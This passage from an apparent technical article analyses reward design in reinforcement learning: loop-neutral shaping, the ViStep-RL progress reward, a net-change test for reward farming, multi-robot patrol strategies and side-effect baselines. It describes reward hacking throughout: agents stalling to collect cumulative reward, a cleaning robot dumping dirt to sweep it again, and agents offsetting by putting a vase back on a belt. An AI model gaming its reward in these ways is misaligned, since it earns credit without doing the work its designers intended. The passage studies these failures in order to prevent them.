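In these examples the potential supplements a reward for the task itself. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses changes in potential as the main reward. It trains agents to work through a series of images, for example reading the text in several photographs and later identifying the one that contained a certain word. Once an agent can no longer see a photograph, it has only what it wrote to its memory.

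Each task comes with a list of subgoals, some of which depend on others. After every action, a program called the verifier checks which subgoals the agent has met with valid evidence. Progress is the fraction of subgoals met, with partial credit for retrieving records from memory. It can fall, because corrupting a stored record undoes every subgoal that relied on it. The reward is the change in progress, minus a penalty for each error.

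Chen and colleagues prove that paying for change is the only way to make loops worthless. Let F(a, b) be the reward for going from progress a to progress b. They call F loop-neutral if the rewards add up to zero round every sequence that finishes at the level of progress where it began. Their theorem is that F is loop-neutral exactly when

F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a)

for some function h of progress.

One direction is the telescoping sum again. If the reward is a difference of this kind, everything in the middle cancels, and round a closed loop the two ends cancel too. For the other direction, suppose F is loop-neutral and define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. Three loops complete the proof:

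- Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
- Going from 0 to a, then to b, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(a) + F(a, b) − h(b) = 0, which rearranges to F(a, b) = h(b) − h(a).

The proof assumes the agent can make jumps, such as going from 0 to a in one step, that a real task may not allow. The same argument works with multi-step routes in place of jumps, as long as the agent can get from any level to any other. It fails where a step is irreversible. Felling a tree, for example, can't be undone, so it isn't part of any loop, and loop-neutrality doesn't limit how large its reward can be.

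Requiring a net reward of exactly zero for every loop is also stricter than necessary to prevent farming. An agent has no incentive to repeat a loop that lowers its total reward, and *ViStep-RL* has some loops like this because it penalizes errors.

With discounting, the theorem needs a different statement, because potential-based rewards around a loop no longer add up to exactly zero. For a loop of L steps starting at s₀, their discounted sum is (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). Jenner and colleagues therefore compare infinite runs instead of loops. They call a reward conservative if all infinite runs from the same state have the same return, which is true exactly when the reward equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some bounded potential Φ.

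### Paying for progress once or at every step

An alternative to rewarding changes in progress is to reward the current level of progress at every step, which Chen and colleagues call a cumulative reward. This isn't loop-neutral, because an agent whose progress is 0.8 receives another 0.8 for each step in which it does nothing.

Take a task with five equal subgoals, one of which is giving the answer, and a limit of 20 steps. One agent meets the other four subgoals on the first step and then sits on them without ever answering. A second makes steady progress and finishes on the last step. Their totals, leaving out charges for errors, are:

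| Agent | Cumulative reward | Incremental reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets four subgoals at once, never answers | 20 × 0.8 = 16 | 0.8 |
| Progresses evenly and finishes at step 20 | (1 + 2 + … + 20)/20 = 10.5 | 1 |

The cumulative reward ranks the failure above the success, while the incremental reward ranks them correctly. The second agent's 10.5 is an overestimate, since five subgoals cannot produce twenty equal increments. An agent that met one subgoal every four steps would collect only 9. With three or more equal subgoals, the cumulative reward always reverses the ranking if the time limit is long enough, and the gap grows with the limit.

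How bad this is depends on whether the agent keeps receiving reward after it answers. Suppose an agent meets four subgoals on the first step and answers on the second. If the reward continues until step 20, the agent collects 19.8, more than the agent that stalls, so prompt completion still earns the higher total. If the answer ends the run, it collects only 1.8 and would do far better to delay answering until the last step.

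Incremental rewards also limit the harm from a faulty verifier. If the verifier overestimates progress by 0.1 at each of the 20 steps, the incremental total is 0.1 too high, while the cumulative total is 2 too high.

To test the difference, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with each kind of reward, using the same training budget. They counted a run as strictly complete only if the agent met every subgoal, including the answer.

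| Progress reward | Strict completion, 500 tasks | Strict completion, 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None, only charges for errors | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Cumulative | 22.6% | 12.0% |

The incremental reward beat the cumulative one by 3.2 percentage points on the 500 tasks (95 percent interval 1.0 to 5.6). The interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not variation between training runs, which can be considerable. The cumulative reward also did slightly worse than no progress reward, by six tasks out of 500 and one out of 200. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor results to repeatedly rewarding the same subgoals. That is plausible, but completion rates alone can't show whether the agents were stalling or had learned less.

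### A rule for writing rewards and a detector for loops

Potential-based shaping and loop-neutrality are rules for writing a reward. They apply before training and cover every loop the agent could find. The net-change test uses the same idea to check a particular piece of behaviour for reward farming, with the reward taken as given.

In the simplest case, there is no discounting, the entire reward is a difference of potentials, the potential depends only on the task-relevant variables, and the test has a tolerance of zero. Every loop then earns zero reward, so the test never flags anything.

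The test and the rule can disagree if any of these assumptions is relaxed. If the tolerance is one position on the bicycle's chain, a single step right counts as no net change. The step earns 2, so the test flags it even though the bicycle is making progress. If the task-relevant variables are a watering robot's position and the potential is the number of plants it has watered, the test flags a robot that waters a plant and returns to its base. If part of the reward isn't shaping, the rule doesn't restrict that part. The can-collecting robot earns its reward on every round, which the rule permits and the test flags.

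Discounting causes a subtler disagreement. Take the corridor of five squares again, with a discount rate of 0.99 and potentials of −10, −7.5, −5 and −2.5 leading up to 0 at the door. A robot that stays on square 0, pushing against the end wall, receives a shaping reward of

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1

on every step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping pays (γ − 1)Φ(s) even when the agent stays put, a positive amount whenever the potential is negative. In 200 steps the robot collects 20 and changes nothing, so the test flags it. A walk to the door collects only 10.15 in shaping reward. Judged by plain sums, the shaping seems to reward idleness more than work.

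Yet the optimal policy does not change. Receiving 0.1 forever has a discounted value of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and so do the four shaping rewards on the walk. Walking also earns the reward of 10 at the door, which is worth 9.70 from four steps away, so walking is worth 19.70 in total, compared with 10 for idling.

The test correctly shows that the idle robot achieves nothing, but it would be wrong to infer from this result that the reward gives the robot a reason to idle. Discounting the rewards in the test wouldn't help, because the discounted sum of repeated rewards of 0.1 is still positive.

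The designer can even remove the flag without changing what the robot should do. Adding 10 to every potential except the door's gives square 0 a potential of 0, so staying there earns nothing. This is another form of the problem with constants in the parcel-carrying example. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state.

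It is less clear whether a small reward for standing still misleads real agents. In the wall task, when Khabibullaev and Dandekar let their agent see only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and used the shortest-path potential, 3 of 10 runs never learned and got stuck in loops. In those runs, timing out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal, about 2.6 against 2.1, so the reward for standing still seemed the likely cause. They then shifted the potential so that it penalized standing still, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, while none of the unshaped runs did. The cause remains unknown, and with so few runs the comparison is only suggestive.

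An agent can get stuck in a loop even if the reward gives it no net gain for looping. The design rule cannot rule this out because it concerns the best policy, which training may not find. A detector is still useful here, but its flag does not prove that the reward is badly written.

### Why such a reward cannot pay for upkeep

Loop-neutrality can make long-run average reward useless for comparing policies in continuing tasks. Suppose the whole reward is an undiscounted difference of potentials, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and the potential always lies between two fixed limits that are B apart. After T steps, the total reward for any policy is Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which lies between −B and B. The average reward per step is therefore at most B/T in size, which shrinks to zero as T grows, so every policy has a long-run average of zero.

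Giving no net reward for a round trip does no harm in errands, where only the final state matters. In *ViStep-RL*, for example, an agent gets the maximum total reward of 1 only by meeting every subgoal without an error. The same isn't true of upkeep, which requires keeping things in a good state throughout the task.

Suppose an agent has to keep a room at 20 degrees, and the potential is minus the number of degrees by which the room is off. An agent that holds the temperature steady earns 0 on every step. An agent that lets the room cool to 10 degrees loses 10 in total, however long the room stays cold. An agent that leaves the room cold for months and warms it up just before the run ends loses nothing overall. All three have a long-run average reward of zero, and if heating carries any penalty, an agent earns more by letting the room go cold.

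The zero average is useful when the potential only supplements another reward. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) includes a proof that shaping leaves the average reward of the optimal policy unchanged. The other reward has to rank good upkeep above neglect, because the potential adds zero to the average for both. If it does, shaping preserves that ranking.

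Discounting seems to offer a way out, and in one version it does. If the reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with the agent's own discount rate in it, every policy returns exactly −Φ(s₀) and the reward ranks nothing. If the designer leaves γ out of the reward but the agent still discounts, the return becomes

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)(Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …).

This does favour a warm room, because a drop in temperature now counts for more than an equal recovery later. But apart from the fixed first term, the return is the same as under a cumulative reward that gives the agent a small amount at every step for the potential of its state.

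Upkeep tasks need a reward for staying in a desired state. The reward that an agent in *ViStep-RL* can exploit by stopping after four finished subgoals is the right one for keeping a room warm. A patrol needs something similar, because its work is never finished either. In the pole-balancing task, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side to which the pole leaned. This did much less harm than the bonus for moving right or down had done on the grid. They explain that a cycle that earns reward can be good when the aim is to keep going as long as possible. The bonus still didn't quite match the goal, since an agent that held the pole perfectly upright would never have earned it.

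## Security patrols, where the best strategy returns to its start

An agent on a continuing task with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier one. If each action always has the same result in a given state and the policy picks one action for each state, the agent then takes the same action as before, reaches the same next state, and repeats the same cycle forever.

The agent's long-run average reward is therefore the average reward of that cycle, as *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes. The cycle restores the whole state, so its net change is zero whichever task-relevant variables someone chooses. The net-change test thus flags every policy of this kind that earns a positive average reward.

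*Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a proof that some optimal policy follows a simple cycle, which passes through each of its states once per lap. Any other cycle splits into simple ones, and its average reward is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well as the whole. For example, a robot that alternates between a loop of 6 steps earning 6 and a loop of 4 steps earning 2 averages 0.8 a step. It would average 1 a step if it kept to the 6-step loop. A loop-neutral reward would avoid the flag, but it would also give every policy a long-run average of zero.

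### Patrolling and idleness

A security patrol is a continuing task that consists of going round in a loop. In *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy*, Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025) model the site as a network of places and roads, with a travel time for each road. A team of identical robots moves along the roads and can wait at the places. The idleness of a place is the time since a robot last left it, or zero while a robot is there. The problem is to plan the robots' movements so that idleness stays low throughout the patrol.

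"Low" idleness can mean a low maximum across all places, a low maximum after weighting places by importance, or a low average. Mallya and colleagues cover all three, and in each case they judge a patrol by the moment when that measure is highest. They also allow limits for particular places, such as a vault that must be visited at least every ten minutes. In *Attrition-Aware Adaptation for Multi-Agent Patrolling* (2023), Goeckner, Li and colleagues minimise average idleness and give each robot a route that begins and ends at the same place. They compare the problem to planning janitors' rounds.

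### Building a patrol from two identical moments

Mallya and colleagues prove that a patrol can repeat itself with almost no loss of quality. Their proof converts any patrol that keeps idleness within bounds, however irregular, into a repeating one.

They first delay the robots' departures slightly, so that each one falls on a multiple of a fixed interval D, such as one second. The order of departures stays the same. The delays raise idleness by a factor of at most 1 + ε, where

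ε = (1/w + 2/I) × D.

Here w is the shortest travel time of any road, and I is the smallest nonzero idleness of any place when a robot arrives somewhere. Halving D halves ε, so the designer can make the loss as small as they like. The formula does not include the number of robots or the number of places.

After this change, the idleness of every place at a departure is a bounded multiple of D, so it has only finitely many possible values. The robots all move at the same constant speed, so they can be at only finitely many points at those moments. Some combination of idleness values and robot positions must therefore eventually repeat.

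The repeating patrol is the stretch between those two moments, repeated indefinitely. If robots have swapped places by the end of the stretch, each one takes over the route that starts where it now stands. The robots visit every place during the stretch, because the idleness of an unvisited place would have grown by the length of the stretch instead of returning to its old value.

The worst idleness of the repeating patrol is at most 1 + ε times that of the original. The construction works for every patrol, including the best one, so some repeating patrol is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. The limits on particular places hold to within the same factor.

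Mallya and colleagues search a record of the patrol for two moments at which idleness and positions match, then adopt the stretch between them as the patrol. Someone applying the net-change test would do the same search, but the test would flag that stretch as exploitative.

They checked the factor in simulations of six real sites, including university campuses and a military base, with between 36 and 116 places. Teams of 5 to 10 robots patrolled each site for 432,000 seconds, or five days. Each robot always went to whichever neighbouring place had the highest idleness, with an occasional random delay to imitate traffic. Mallya and colleagues then built repeating patrols with D set to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. These are the results for five robots on the site they call Campus A, where idleness is the average over all places at the worst moment, in seconds:

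| | Original | D = 1 | D = 2 | D = 3 | D = 4 | D = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average idleness | 949 | 986 | 1,020 | 1,061 | 1,092 | 1,128 |
| Guaranteed limit | – | 1,136 | 1,323 | 1,510 | 1,697 | 1,884 |

With D at 3 seconds, ε is 0.591 and the limit is 1.591 × 949, or 1,510. The repeating patrol reached 1,061, which is 12 percent worse than the original and well below the limit. It stayed within the limit in all the other simulations too.

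In the simulations, the repeating patrols performed similarly to the originals, but the originals may have been far from the best. On Campus A, average idleness was higher with ten robots (1,119 seconds) than with five (949 seconds), although both groups followed the same rule. The proof, rather than the simulations, supports the claim that a repeating patrol can be nearly optimal.

### Counting idleness as task-relevant

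If the task-relevant variables are only the robots' positions, one could blame the flag on a poor choice of variables. The obvious fix is to add idleness, since the patrol is meant to keep it low.

Three places, A, B and C, are each one minute's walk from the other two. A guard earns a reward of 1 for each visit. Two guards have each just walked the full round from A to B to C and back to A. One now repeats the round, while the other goes back and forth between A and B. The table gives the idleness of A, B and C in minutes, in that order.

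| Minute | Full round: guard at | Idleness | Shuttle: guard at | Idleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0, 2, 1 | A | 0, 2, 1 |
| 1 | B | 1, 0, 2 | B | 1, 0, 2 |
| 2 | C | 2, 1, 0 | A | 0, 1, 3 |
| 3 | A | 0, 2, 1 | B | 1, 0, 4 |
| 4 | B | 1, 0, 2 | A | 0, 1, 5 |

After three minutes, the guard on the full round is back at A with every idleness value the same as at the start, and has collected 3. With a tolerance of zero, the test wrongly flags the round. The shuttling guard is at A in minute 2 and again in minute 4, and collects 2 in between, but the idleness of C rises from 3 to 5. Because the idleness of C keeps growing, the test never flags the shuttling, though it should.

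The same thing happens on larger sites. If a guard moves in whole minutes and no place goes unvisited for longer than some fixed limit, there are only finitely many combinations of position and idleness, so one of them must recur. The test therefore flags every patrol whose visits earn reward, unless the patrol lets the idleness of some place grow without limit.

A designer could treat growth in idleness as a bad sign, so that the test would flag the shuttling guard and clear the full round. However, the test would also clear a guard who shuttles between A and B and visits C once an hour. Every idleness value returns to its starting level by the end of each hour, so the net change is zero, as it is for the full round, even though C is unguarded for almost the whole hour.

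Capping idleness doesn't help either. If the record counts anything above ten minutes as ten, the value for C soon stops rising while the guard shuttles. The test then flags both the shuttling and the full round.

### Measuring the whole loop

These patrols differ in how long places go unvisited. The longest gap between visits is easy to find from a full record of the loop, provided one includes the gap from a place's last visit in one lap to its first visit in the next.

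| Patrol | Reward per minute | Change in idleness over a lap | Longest idleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round | 1 | None | 3 minutes |
| Shuttle, with C once an hour | 1 | None | 60 minutes |
| Shuttle, never visiting C | 1 | C rises by 2 minutes | No limit |

In *Optimal strategies for patrolling fences*, Haeupler, Kuhn and colleagues (2018) define a patrol as having an idle time of T if at least one guard visits each point of the fence during every interval of length T. This requirement applies throughout the patrol, so a guard can't meet it by visiting neglected points just before the end of a lap.

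Their results also show that a loop's shape is a poor guide to its quality. Suppose every point of a straight fence needs a visit once a minute, and each guard walks 80 metres a minute. Each guard can cover 40 metres by going back and forth, and no schedule for guards of equal speed does better. On a circular fence, the same guards can cover 80 metres each by spacing themselves evenly and walking in the same direction. Going back and forth is the best strategy on a straight fence, but it covers half as much of a circular fence as walking in one direction, and in the Boat Race it was the exploit.

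Different measures of the whole loop can still disagree. In *Frequency-Based Patrolling with Heterogeneous Agents and Limited Communication*, Mao and Ray (2014) used reinforcement learning to train patrols and judged them by how often they visited each place. In one experiment, two agents patrolled a ring of 20 places, each of which needed a visit on 9 percent of steps. After about 200,000 steps of training, the agents came within 1 percentage point of this target, and they ended up going left or right about equally often.

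A visit rate doesn't measure how evenly the visits are spaced. Two agents on opposite sides of the ring, moving in the same direction, would visit every place once every 10 steps. If each agent instead chose every move by tossing a coin, it would take 100 steps on average to reach the place opposite its starting point. The average visit rate would be the same, but some places would occasionally go a very long time without a visit.

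To train a guard to keep idleness low, a designer can subtract the total idleness of all places from the reward at every step. In the three-place example, the penalty is 3 a minute for the full round and grows with every lap for shuttling, so the reward ranks the two patrols correctly. But the test flags neither patrol, because every total is negative. Adding a large enough constant to the reward would change that, as in the parcel-carrying example.

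### Intruders who watch the patrol

Low idleness may not be enough to stop an intruder. Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, describe four robots patrolling a circular fence 100 metres long at one metre a second. Idleness is lowest when the robots are evenly spaced and all move in the same direction, so that one passes each point every 25 seconds. An intruder who knows this pattern and needs 20 seconds to get through the fence can always succeed by starting just behind a robot.

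Agmon and colleagues therefore have the robots turn round at random. At each step, all of them go straight on with probability p or turn round together with probability 1 − p. An algorithm finds the value of p that maximises the chance of detection at the weakest point of the fence. In the cases it covers, this chance is above zero, whereas with a fixed round it is zero. In an example where neighbouring robots were 16 steps apart, the best value of p was above 0.8 for every break-in time they considered, so the robots would turn round at fewer than one step in five on average.

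Random turning helps only when a break-in takes at least about half the time between one robot's visit and the next, but less than the full time. If it takes less than half, there is always some point that no robot can reach in time, and an intruder who knows the robots' positions will choose it. If it takes the full time or longer, the fixed round catches everybody, and turning at random can only make things worse.

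The three-place example shows the same pattern. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (Alpern and Katsikas, 2019) studies an intruder who waits at her target and can see whether the guard is there. Time runs in whole minutes, and the guard stops a break-in if he is at the target during any minute of it. If the guard moves to one of the other two places at random each minute, the chance of stopping a break-in that takes m minutes is 1 − (1/2)ᵐ⁻¹. The table compares this with the full round.

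| Length of break-in | Full round, intruder can't watch | Full round, intruder watches | Random moves, intruder watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 minutes | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

An intruder who can't watch the guard has to guess when to break in. If the guard starts the round at a random point, a two-minute break-in overlaps with the guard's visit two times out of three. According to *Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020), a regular round from a random starting point is the guard's best strategy against such an intruder on any circular network. An intruder who can watch attacks as soon as the guard leaves and finishes before the guard returns. The full round has the same states, rewards and net change in both cases, but its chance of stopping a two-minute break-in falls from 2/3 to zero.

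Alpern traces his interest in the problem to the New York subway of the 1970s, when a uniformed policeman rode on every train. For at least the first months, the policeman walked from one end of the ten-car train to the other and back. If he took one minute per car, a mugger in the end car could start as soon as the policeman left and have 17 minutes to finish.

The net-change test still fails if the patrol is randomised. Whenever a guard's last three visits were to B, C and A in that order, the idleness values are 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, regardless of earlier visits. A guard who moves at random among the three places will repeatedly make those three visits in a row. If visits earn reward, the test flags the guard each time the sequence recurs.

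Researchers judge such patrols by probabilities and averages over the whole process. John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026), in *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, use three measures:

- the average time the guard takes to get from one place to another
- the chance of catching an intruder who picks the worst possible place and moment
- the unpredictability of the time between visits to the same place

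These measures can favour different patrols. John and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four places, where the guard has to visit the two middle places twice as often as the ends. If the guard's next move can depend only on the current place, the best patrol takes about 4.2 steps on average to reach a randomly chosen place. A guard who also remembers the direction of travel can sweep from end to end, which lowers the average to about 2.6. But the sweep returns to each end exactly every six steps, so an intruder there can time a break-in between visits.

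*Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) describes the same conflict. Variation in the time between visits is normally a flaw in a patrol, but it is an advantage against an intruder who can observe the pattern. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) concerns sabotage that does harm until somebody finds it, such as a hidden listening device. Its measure is the expected time until discovery at the location where that time is longest.

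All these measures require assumptions about the intruder, such as how long a break-in takes and what the intruder can see. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) therefore recommends testing a patrol against a simulated attacker as well as measuring its idleness.

### Deterrence

A patrol's best result is that nobody tries to break in. *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries* (Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni, 2009) models the patrol as a game in which the intruder learns the guard's strategy, then decides whether and where to attack, and stays away if it expects to be caught.

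Their method first looks for a fixed route that ends where it began, visits every target, and never leaves a target alone for longer than a break-in there would take. If such a route exists, an attack can never succeed, so a rational intruder doesn't attempt one. The route is then an optimal patrol, and by definition it returns to its start.

Such a route doesn't always exist. In one of their examples, with five targets and break-in times of 8 or 9 turns, the shortest round trip between two of the targets takes longer than a break-in at either. In such cases, the method looks for the best patrol with random moves.

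Basilico and colleagues give the guard the same payoff when an intruder is caught as when nobody attacks. A bonus for captures would give the guard a reason to let intruders try. Suppose the guard gets 10 if the site stays safe and 0 if an attack succeeds. A patrol that deters everyone yields 10, while one that tempts an intruder and catches him 80 percent of the time averages 8. With a bonus of 5 for each capture, the tempting patrol averages 0.8 × 15 = 12, so the guard does better by putting the site at risk.

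A successful deterrent may therefore leave the state unchanged. The guard ends the night where the round began, nothing is missing, and nobody has been caught. The record would look the same if no intruder had ever been interested in the site. Telling these cases apart requires estimating what would have happened without the guard.

Deterrence may also explain why guards wear uniforms. In the game that Alpern and Katsikas study, a uniform only helps the intruder, who can see when the guard has gone. They suggest that if the chance of being caught is high enough, a visible guard may persuade the intruder to give up. The guard would then make fewer arrests, and someone who judged the guard by arrests would mistake the uniform's success for worse performance.

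## Maintenance and monitoring, and comparison with doing nothing

A complete record of a patrol shows how long each place went unvisited, which is enough to tell a good patrol from a bad one. An equally complete record of maintenance work, however, may not show who made the work necessary.

### Two robots with the same record

Two robots each look after a room for an eight-hour shift, and each earns a reward of 1 for every gram of dust it sweeps up. In the first room, a ventilation shaft drops 10 grams of dust on the floor at the start of every hour, and the robot, called the sweeper, sweeps it up at half past. No dust falls in the second room, but its robot, called the dumper, starts with 10 grams in its bin. It tips the dust onto the floor at the start of every hour and sweeps it up again at half past.

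Both floors go from clean to dirty to clean every hour, and both robots earn a reward of 10 an hour. If the task-relevant variable is the dust on the floor, both loops have a net change of zero, so the net-change test flags both robots. Measuring the dust throughout the loop doesn't help, because in both rooms 10 grams lie on the floor for exactly half of every hour. Adding the bin's contents to the variables distinguishes the robots at first, because the sweeper's bin gains 10 grams an hour and the dumper's doesn't. But once somebody empties the sweeper's bin, its loop also has a net change of zero.

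The cleaning agent that makes its own mess appeared in print before the bicycle that rode in circles. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, warned that a cleaner judged by the dirt it removes will bring in a load of dirt each morning. In a later edition of the chapter, the agent dumps the dirt it has just collected and cleans it up again. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, likewise thought a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might create work on purpose.

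The textbook's remedy is to change the reward, for example to one point for each clean square at each moment. The dumper would then double its reward by not dumping out its bin. But the net-change test uses the existing reward, so it must still distinguish between the two robots.

A closely related measure has the same difficulty. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024) asked people watching a robot to estimate what percentage of its task was complete. Ideally, the estimate depends only on the current state, not on how the robot reached it. In one study, 18 people rated a robot making tea. When it failed to pick up the stirrer and went through the motions without it, their average rating ended at 61, compared with 92 for a perfect run.

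Yu and colleagues suggest that such ratings could expose a robot that ejects dirt and cleans the same room repeatedly instead of moving on to the next. They did not test this, but it should work for a task with a fixed list of rooms. It would not rule out reward farming by the sweeper, whose room is no cleaner at the end of the shift than at the start.

### Comparing the robots with idle ones

The two rooms would look very different if the robots had done nothing. The main fix for the net-change test is therefore to compare the state at the end of a loop with the inaction baseline instead of with the state at the loop's start. The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached if the agent had done nothing.

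Let V(s) be the value of the task-relevant variables in state s. Here it is minus the number of grams on the floor. For a loop of n steps that starts at time t, the benefit is

V(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(s∅ₜ₊ₙ),

where s∅ₜ₊ₙ is the inaction baseline for that moment. The repaired test flags a loop if it collects reward and its benefit is zero or less.

After the first hour, the sweeper's floor is clean. Without the sweeper it would have 10 grams of dust on it, so the benefit is 0 − (−10) = 10. The dumper's floor is clean too, but it would also have been clean without the dumper, so the benefit is 0. The repaired test clears the sweeper and flags the dumper. These are the results for a whole shift:

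| Over eight hours | Sweeper | Dumper |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 80 | 80 |
| Net change in dust on the floor | 0 | 0 |
| Dust at the end | 0 g | 0 g |
| Dust at the end with an idle robot | 80 g | 0 g |
| Benefit at the end | 80 | 0 |
| Benefit throughout the shift | 320 gram-hours | −40 gram-hours |

The last row compares the floors at every moment instead of only at the end. A gram of dust that lies on the floor for an hour counts as one gram-hour. If the sweeper were idle, there would be 10 grams on the floor for the first hour, 20 for the second and so on, for a total of 360 gram-hours. With the sweeper working, the total is only 40. The total is also 40 with the dumper working, but it would be zero if the dumper were idle, so the room would be better off with the dumper switched off. This measure suits upkeep better because the condition of the room matters all day.

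V has a sign, unlike the distance in the original test, so the repaired test can distinguish a robot that dirties a clean floor from one that cleans a dirty floor.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the same dividing line between beneficial and detrimental agents. Their baseline value is the return the designer can expect, judged by the designer's true preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. They point out that comparing an agent with the best possible performance, as is more usual, can't show whether it does harm. A sweeper that misses one gram in ten falls short of the best but still leaves the room much cleaner than it would be without the sweeper.

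### How much of the work was necessary

Many robots would fall between the sweeper and the dumper. Suppose the sweeper's wheels bring in 3 grams of dust an hour. It sweeps up 13 grams and earns 13, and its benefit is 10. Suppose a second sweeper tips 90 grams out of its bin every hour. It sweeps up 100 grams and earns 100, and its benefit is also 10. The repaired test clears both robots because both benefits are positive.

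Comparing the amounts of reward and benefit is more informative. The robot with dirty wheels earns 3 more in reward than it produces in benefit, and the dishonest one earns 90 more. In both cases the excess equals the number of grams of dust that the robot itself put on the floor. The comparison is easy here because a gram counts as 1 in both reward and benefit. In general, somebody has to decide how much reward a given benefit deserves.

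The result also depends on which agents stand idle in the comparison. Suppose two dumpers work in adjoining rooms, and each tips its dust into the other's room. If only one stands idle, the other keeps tipping dust into the idle robot's room, and nobody sweeps it up. Each robot therefore appears to do useful work. If both stand idle, both rooms stay clean, so the pair provides no benefit.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

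Researchers have studied such baselines mainly to prevent side effects, which are unwanted changes that an agent causes while it pursues its task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward of

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

at each step. Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets how much deviations count. They compare three baselines:

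- The starting state is the state in which the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state it would now be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

Comparing with the starting state causes problems when the environment changes by itself. In one small test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But the penalty counts eaten sushi as a deviation from the starting state, so the agent has a reason to keep the dish from the customer. Amodei and colleagues had predicted that an agent with such a penalty would resist all changes, including those made by others. *Low impact agency* (2023),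 a review of this research, sets the starting state aside because it leads to stagnation.

The inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer would eat the sushi even if the agent did nothing. It fails in another environment, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each run lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

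If the agent does nothing, however, the vase breaks. An intact vase is therefore a deviation, and the agent may be penalized for it on every remaining step. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, the agent loses 15 by leaving the vase in safety. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it is penalized only for the few steps until the vase breaks, and it keeps its reward of 50. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, the baseline also contains a safe vase, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

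They tested this by training simple agents for 10,000 runs with each baseline and several ways of measuring deviation. For each combination, they chose the β that gave the best results and averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi off the belt under two of three kinds of measure | Agent leaves the vase in safety |
| Inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent puts the vase back under five of eight measures |
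| Stepwise inaction | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent leaves the vase in safety |

Two of the measures that avoided offsetting count only irreversible losses. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so they don't penalize it and there is nothing to offset. Results were mixed for one other measure.

The stepwise baseline did best in these two environments, and researchers still choose it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalises each effect only once and does not penalise an agent for doing nothing. The experiments are only modest support for that preference, because an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1 in the vase environment, so a penalty there could lower the score but barely raise it.

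### Why no change can be good or bad

A difference of zero is a good result in research on side effects, where it means that the agent disturbed nothing, but a bad one under the net-change test, where it means that the agent earned reward without any net change in the task-relevant state. These readings can both be right because they apply to different variables. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat everything else. For example, a cleaning robot should change the amount of dust and leave the vases as they are.

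The table shows what a designer would want in four cases.

| Variable | Change from the start | Difference from inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel that the agent has to deliver | Yes | Yes |
| Floor that it has to keep clean | No | Yes |
| Vase that has nothing to do with its task | No | No |
| Sushi that a customer is about to eat | Yes | No |

The net-change test works for the parcel because an undelivered parcel shows no change, whether compared with its starting state or with the result of doing nothing. In the floor example, the two comparisons disagree, and only the comparison with doing nothing shows the effect of the sweeper's work.

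At the end of each hour, the dumper's floor matches the row for the vase. A side-effects penalty applied then would be zero, which is correct as a measure of lasting harm. The objection is that the dumper earned 10 for leaving things as they were.

Applying either reading to the wrong variable leads to bad behaviour. If a designer penalised the sweeper for any difference between the amount of dust on the floor and the amount there would have been had it done nothing, the sweeper would lose reward for leaving the floor clean. It could avoid the penalty by sweeping up the dust, collecting its reward and tipping the dust out again, just as the other agent put the vase back on the belt.

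### When the robot's own mess becomes the baseline

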